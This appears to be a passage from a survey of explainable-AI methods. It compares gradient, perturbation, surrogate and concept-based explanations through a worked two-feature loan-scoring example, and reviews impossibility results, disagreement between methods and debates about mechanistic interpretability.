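*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares explained AI advice with combining independent judgments by people and an AI. The combined judgments were more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, which involved 1,423 people. Explanations gave expert dermatologists no improvement over plain AI advice, while combining judgments raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The combination did worse only in a study of fake hotel reviews, where people on their own were right just 51.1% of the time, so their independent judgments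 were of little use.

### Which rankings hold from one test to the next

No family leads in every test. Integrated gradients beat RISE on all three networks in the synthetic bird test, but perturbation methods were better at locating planted patches. In Colin and colleagues' study, occlusion was more useful than integrated gradients for the dogs and wolves but not for the leaves. The ranking depends on whether the important feature is a large area or a fine detail.

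Results for built-in explanations vary even more from test to test. BagNet had the best scores on the synthetic birds. People chose the right answer among four much more often with Grad-CAM than with BagNet, but BagNet did better when they judged one answer at a time. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly with both the dogs and the leaves, although it was the least repeatable method on the chest X-rays.

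Some results are more consistent across tests. ProtoPNet's matches often scored poorly on the automatic measure and made little sense to human participants. Guided backpropagation is prone to false alarms, whether the test uses random weights or a tag that the network ignores. Heatmaps were of little help with a model's mistakes in both user studies that tested this.

None of these tests ranks global surrogates against the other families. The closest equivalent is Tan and colleagues' check on the New York police formula. That formula is a simple sum, which their type of surrogate can represent exactly, so its success is weak evidence of how a surrogate would do on a network with a planted shortcut.

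## How the families differ and where they overlap

Tests on large networks show which methods do better at a task, but nobody can check the explanations by hand. A model with two features is small enough to check, and it shows that correct explanations of the same decision can look contradictory.

### One loan score explained in every way

Suppose a bank scores loan applications by how well they are secured:

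f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Here x₁ is the share of the loan that a guarantor covers and x₂ is the share that collateral covers. An applicant with full cover from both, (1, 1), scores 1. The baseline applicant has neither, (0, 0), and scores 0.

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, far above the limit of 1. A slightly smaller guarantee leaves the score unchanged, and so does slightly less collateral, so the gradient is 0 for both. Removing the guarantor altogether gives

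f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

and removing the collateral gives the same result.

As with the two kinds of arrears, the feature added first raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Integrated gradients follows the path (t, t), on which the score is min(1, 2t). The gradient for each feature is 1 up to t = 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 1 in each feature gives each an attribution of 0.5.

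A linear surrogate can be fitted, with equal weights, to the four applicants who have full cover or none from each source. Their average score is 1 with a guarantor and 0.5 without, so the coefficient is 0.5, and collateral gets the same. The overall average of 0.75 fixes the constant at 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25:

g = 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

For this applicant g is 1.25, although the bank never gives a score above 1.

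A decision tree with three leaves does better on the same four cases. It outputs 1 if the guarantor covers more than half the loan, 1 if the collateral does, and 0 otherwise. The tree makes it easy to see that either form of security is enough. But an applicant with 30% cover from each gets 0 from the tree and 0.6 from the bank.

The bank's formula can also be written as a neural network with one hidden node, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). The node outputs the unsecured share of the loan and is most active at (0, 0). Finally, the bank could train a new model that first predicts whether an applicant "has security" and then bases the score on that concept alone. The new model's rule is explicit, but it may score applicants with partial cover differently from the old model.

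| Explanation | Result | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | Would slightly less cover lower the score? |
| Removing one feature | 0 and 0 | Would losing either form of security lower the score? |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | How can the gain over the baseline be divided? |
| Linear surrogate | 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | How much does each form add on average in the four cases? |
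| Decision tree | Either is enough | What simple rule reproduces the four scores? |
| Hidden node | The unsecured share | What does the network compute before the score? |
| Concept model | "Has security" gives 1 | How does the new model decide? |

Reading all the numbers as "importance" can lead to mistakes. A reader might wrongly conclude from a zero that the bank ignores guarantors, or from 0.5 that losing the guarantor would halve the score.

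### Disputed borders

Researchers disagree about where some of these methods belong. Speith compared how different taxonomies classify integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between an output and a baseline output backward through a network. McDermid and colleagues (2021) call DeepLIFT a perturbation method and integrated gradients a gradient method. Samek and Müller instead list DeepLIFT under methods that use a model's structure and integrated gradients under local perturbations.

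Integrated gradients can reasonably be classed as a perturbation method or a gradient method, because it moves the loan applicant from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is a perturbation, and calculates gradients along the way. If the families are separated by the access a method needs, both methods belong in the gradients and node visualisation family.

LIME appears in the same comparison as a surrogate model, as "explanation by simplification" and as a feature importance method. The first two labels differ only in name, since Speith points out that explanation by simplification means using a surrogate. The third classifies LIME by the scores that the surrogate provides rather than by the surrogate itself. Speith's own taxonomy avoids the conflict by allowing a method more than one entry.

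Methods that work alike may also rest on different ideas of what an explanation is. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) assigns four gradient methods to four philosophical positions, based on how the original papers justified them. With the plain gradient, for example, the explanation is treated as a fact about the model that anyone can calculate, whereas with integrated gradients it holds only relative to a reference point, or baseline. Labels such as "postmodern" for integrated gradients are debatable, but the two methods do differ in this way. In the loan example, a new baseline would change the integrated gradients value of 0.5 and leave the plain gradient at 0.

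### What perturbation methods share

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features and seeing what difference it makes, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the effect of each feature.

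In the loan example, occlusion and Shapley values remove features in the same way and measure the same score. They differ only in how they summarise the results, which explains the gap between 0 and 0.5.

The method of removal matters just as much. Suppose half of all applicants have a full guarantee and half have full collateral, independently of each other, and a removed feature takes its value from a random applicant. With both features removed, the average score is 0.75. Restoring either one raises it to 1, and then restoring the other adds nothing. For the same applicant and bank, the Shapley values are now (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125 each, a quarter of what they were.

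Changing which model behaviour is explained can turn a local method into a global one. A permutation test, for instance, shuffles one feature's values among all the inputs and records how much the model's error grows. Covert and colleagues recombined the three choices to create and compare more than 60 new methods.

They favour conditional sampling because it is the only option consistent with the standard rules of probability. That is a good reason if the goal is to measure how much information a feature carries, but a weaker one if the goal is to explain a decision in a refusal letter.

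### Gradients as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, went further and brought gradient and perturbation methods under one formula. They treat each explanation as the simple model g* that best imitates the opaque model f near an input x₀:

g* = argmin_g E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, E is the average over such changes, and the loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f. Eight well-known methods use a linear g and differ only in the loss and the neighbourhood, meaning the changes they consider. The table shows six of them.

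| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A vanishingly small cloud of points around the input | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | A wider cloud | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients | The line from an all-zero baseline to the input | Gradient |
| LIME | Copies with features removed, with more weight on those close to the input | Output |
| KernelSHAP | Copies with features removed, with Shapley weights | Output |
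| Occlusion | Changes to one feature at a time | Output |

This works for the gradient methods because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, and the average of a set of gradients is the one with the smallest average squared distance from them. Averaging over a cloud of points gives SmoothGrad, and shrinking the cloud to a single point gives the plain gradient. Averaging along the line gives integrated gradients, apart from the final multiplication by the input.

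For the loan score, SmoothGrad's result depends strongly on the size of the neighbourhood it samples. Suppose the samples are normally distributed around (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the formula also applies to inputs outside the range from 0 to 1. About 24% of the samples then have x₁ + x₂ below 1, where the gradient is 1, so SmoothGrad gives each feature 0.24. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives each feature practically 0.

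Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple type can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood.

For the loan score and linear explanations, d is 0.25. The surrogate 0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ achieves this minimum, with errors of exactly 0.25 at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The plain gradient corresponds to the explanation "the score is 1", which is exact near this applicant but wrong by 1 at the baseline. The best explanation therefore depends on which inputs it should cover.

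Han and colleagues suggest choosing between methods by testing whether the explanation returns the opaque model's weights when that model is itself linear. With continuous features such as income, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass this test, while integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the earlier formula 2 × income − 3 × debts, with an income of 3 and two debts, these four methods return 6 and −6 instead of 2 and −3.

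This is a failure only if the user wants to know the weights. Someone who asks how many points an applicant's income contributed needs the 6. The test is more useful for checking which kind of number a method returns than for ranking methods.

The experiments in the same study show that the ranking of explanation methods can depend on how a researcher tests them. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method had marked as unimportant. When the researchers set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best. When they added a little noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

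The formula describes only how outputs depend on inputs, so it does not cover Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT or the study of single nodes. Model extraction would fit if the neighbourhood were the whole range of inputs and g could be a tree. Architecture modification remains separate because it changes f itself.

### When an attribution can't tell models apart

Loan applicants often want to know whether raising a feature would raise their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of methods, the attribution alone may answer this no better than a guess.

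The theorem covers methods that are both complete (the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution must be the same as if its function were the entire model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range of interest. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line segments elsewhere, as neural networks of a reasonable size are.

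An example with one feature shows the idea. An applicant earns $50,000, so x = 5, and the baseline is an income of zero. Compare two models:

- A(x) = 0.2x
- B(x) = 0.3x up to x = 4, then 1.2 − 0.2(x − 4)

Models A and B both give 0 at the baseline and 1 to this applicant, so any complete method gives income an attribution of 1 in both. Yet a small pay rise increases the score in model A and lowers it in model B. Adding features that the models don't use doesn't help, because linearity requires income's attribution to stay the same.

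In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues choose any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, and construct a model that has both by adjusting it far away from the applicant. They state the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling":

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour when it is present, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second. Each is calculated for the model on which the test does worst. For any test of this kind, the two add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5).

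This is a worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to guessing at predicting whether a change would have a noticeable effect and in which direction. On simple tables of data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method they tried was about as good as guessing.

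The theorem does not cover every case. In a linear model, the attributions do reveal the direction. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at that point. The simplest way around the theorem is to raise the income in the application and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated queries once the user has a precise question. The theorem is therefore an argument against compressing the results of input perturbation into one number per feature and then using that number to answer a different question, not against input perturbation itself.

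Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of result to more methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs that the prediction alone left possible. Unless the model's complexity is limited, gradients and counterfactuals fail this modest requirement for smooth functions, and Shapley values and anchors (rules describing a region where most inputs get the same output) fail it for decision trees.

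The same methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple in a suitable sense. Suppose an applicant's gradient for income is zero. An applicant who earns $10,000 more could still get any score if the model's slope can change arbitrarily fast. But if the slope changes by at most 0.02 for each $10,000, the two scores can differ by at most ½ × 0.02 × 1² = 0.01. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest publishing explanations together with facts about the model's stability, which a lender could do. Most of the explanations described so far come without such a guarantee.

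### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees were bothered when methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but paid little attention to differences in the numbers themselves.

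Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. If one method's top three features are income, debts and age, and another's are income, age and savings, the methods share two, so *feature agreement* is 2/3. Only income is in the same position, so *rank agreement* is 1/3. Two other measures also compare the sign of each feature, and the last two compare how the methods order a chosen set of features.

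They applied the measures to six methods on four datasets:

- On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
- On a network that sorts news stories by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- On photographs divided into larger regions, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. On single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

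Feature agreement was higher for COMPAS, but that means little because two methods that each picked five of its seven features at random would share 71% of them on average. Disagreement was generally at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

The pattern fits Han and colleagues' account. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but methods from different pairs agreed poorly on the tabular data. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise because the methods measure different things, as with the 0 and 0.5 in the loan example. This doesn't help users who don't know what their chosen method measures. In a second study, 86% of the responses on how to resolve a disagreement either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no rule. When explanations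 conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could confuse users less, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can miss the same thing. Training a model this way is, in effect, also a kind of architecture modification.

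Explanations from the same method can also change when the model is retrained. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that with strongly correlated features, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning it ranks every feature. Suppose one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each model, so it can't be stable. Declaring a tie makes the ranking stable but incomplete.

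Caraker and colleagues found that feature rankings were unstable in this way in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting ties. This suits a claim about which features matter for predicting default in general. But a refusal letter has to describe the one model used to refuse the loan, and an average over 25 models could include a reason that model did not use.

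### The families side by side

The table compares the families in their usual form. Gradients and node visualisation share a column because both need the trained network's internals.

| | Architecture modification | Gradients and node visualisation | Input perturbation | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, training data and often concept labels | Trained weights | Queries | Queries or recorded outputs, and representative inputs |
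| Cost | Training a new model | From one backward pass to training a large sparse autoencoder | From two runs to hundreds of thousands per explanation | Many queries and one training run |
| Type of model | Mostly neural networks | Mostly neural networks | Any | Any, but hard for free text |
| Scope | Local and global | Gradients local, nodes more general | Mostly local | Global |
| Form of output | Concept scores, built-in heatmaps, small circuits | Heatmaps, pictures or texts that activate a node | Feature scores, counterfactuals | Trees, rules, curves |
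| What it reveals | Some of the new model's own steps | Where the output is sensitive, and what nodes respond to | How the output changes with the input | The main pattern in the outputs |
| Typical failure | Concept scores carry hidden information | Flat gradients, or plausible maps of the wrong evidence | Unrealistic inputs, or interactions lost in a single score | Right outputs for the wrong reasons, and missed rare cases |

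The families differ in when they require work. A bank builds a new architecture or a surrogate once and can then explain any number of decisions with almost no further work, whereas KernelSHAP needs as much computation for the thousandth refusal as for the first. Perturbation may still take less work overall for a bank that rarely has to explain a decision.

Some failures in the table are also easier to notice than others. Comparing an extracted tree's outputs with the original model's reveals the tree's errors, but hidden information in a concept score can go unnoticed until a correction makes the model worse.

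### Explaining one output or the whole system

Readers could use the table to pick the right method for each situation. Kästner and Crook call this the "divide-and-conquer" strategy and argue that it can never adequately explain how a complex system works as a whole, because each method picks up one kind of information and the results remain unconnected. A person could collect LIME scores and counterfactuals for thousands of decisions and still not know how the model will treat an unfamiliar kind of input.

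Knowing that matters most for safety, because nobody can test every input in advance. Kästner and Crook cite a case where CLIP classified an apple as an iPod, an error that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. They argue that researchers should study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by finding its working parts and how they fit together. This approach is called *mechanistic interpretability*, and its goal is what they call a holistic explanation.

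Their main example is a study of curve detection in GoogLeNet by Chris Olah and colleagues. The researchers generated pictures for nodes in the first five layers, grouped the nodes by what they responded to, and traced the connections between them. They found that simple edge detectors feed into line detectors, which feed into curve detectors. They then tested the curve detectors on artificial curves with different fills and colours, to rule out that the nodes were recognising particular curved objects. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to match their description, and it responded much like the original.

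The description passed the unusually demanding test of rebuilding the mechanism. Most of the individual techniques were already familiar from node visualisation. According to Kästner and Crook, the approach is distinctive because researchers combine such techniques to test and refine a single account.

One objection they consider is that nobody could examine the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, one by one. They reply that patterns recur, as in the curve detectors, where about 50,000 parameters carry out an algorithm that takes a few sentences to describe. Another objection is that new systems appear faster than anyone can study them. They reply that findings may carry over from one system to the next, and that a requirement that takes time to meet would allow time for a political response. They also concede that the work is expensive, may be worthwhile only when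 the stakes are high, and complements the other methods.

Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) suggests that many people never need a holistic explanation, because a system is opaque only relative to someone who lacks the knowledge their role requires. The bank clerk who enters an application has to know the system's inputs and outputs. The applicant and the auditor have to know why it reached its result, meaning which facts about the world it responds to. Only the engineers who build and repair the system need to know how it works inside and where each step takes place. Zednik observes that making a system transparent to several of these people involves examining the world rather than the system's internal workings.

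*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations for a different purpose, scientific discovery. If a model predicts a disease well, an imperfect explanation of it may suggest a hypothesis about the disease. The explanation doesn't have to be completely faithful, because researchers can test the hypothesis in the laboratory. Oh restricts this defence to accessible models used in science and to explanations whose limits users acknowledge and test. The defence doesn't cover a lender whose refusal letter gives the wrong reason, since no experiment follows to test that reason.

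The impossibility theorem supports Kästner and Crook's criticism, since an attribution for one input may reveal nothing about the model's behaviour even on nearby inputs. There is less evidence for their positive proposal. The curve study explains one mechanism in the early layers of a small image classifier, and each attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a single run.

How much explanation someone needs also depends on what they plan to do. The applicant with a guarantor and collateral only needs to know that either would have been enough, which three more runs of the model would show. A bank that plans to use the same model in another country, where guarantees and collateral take forms that weren't in the training data, needs more explanation than three runs can provide.
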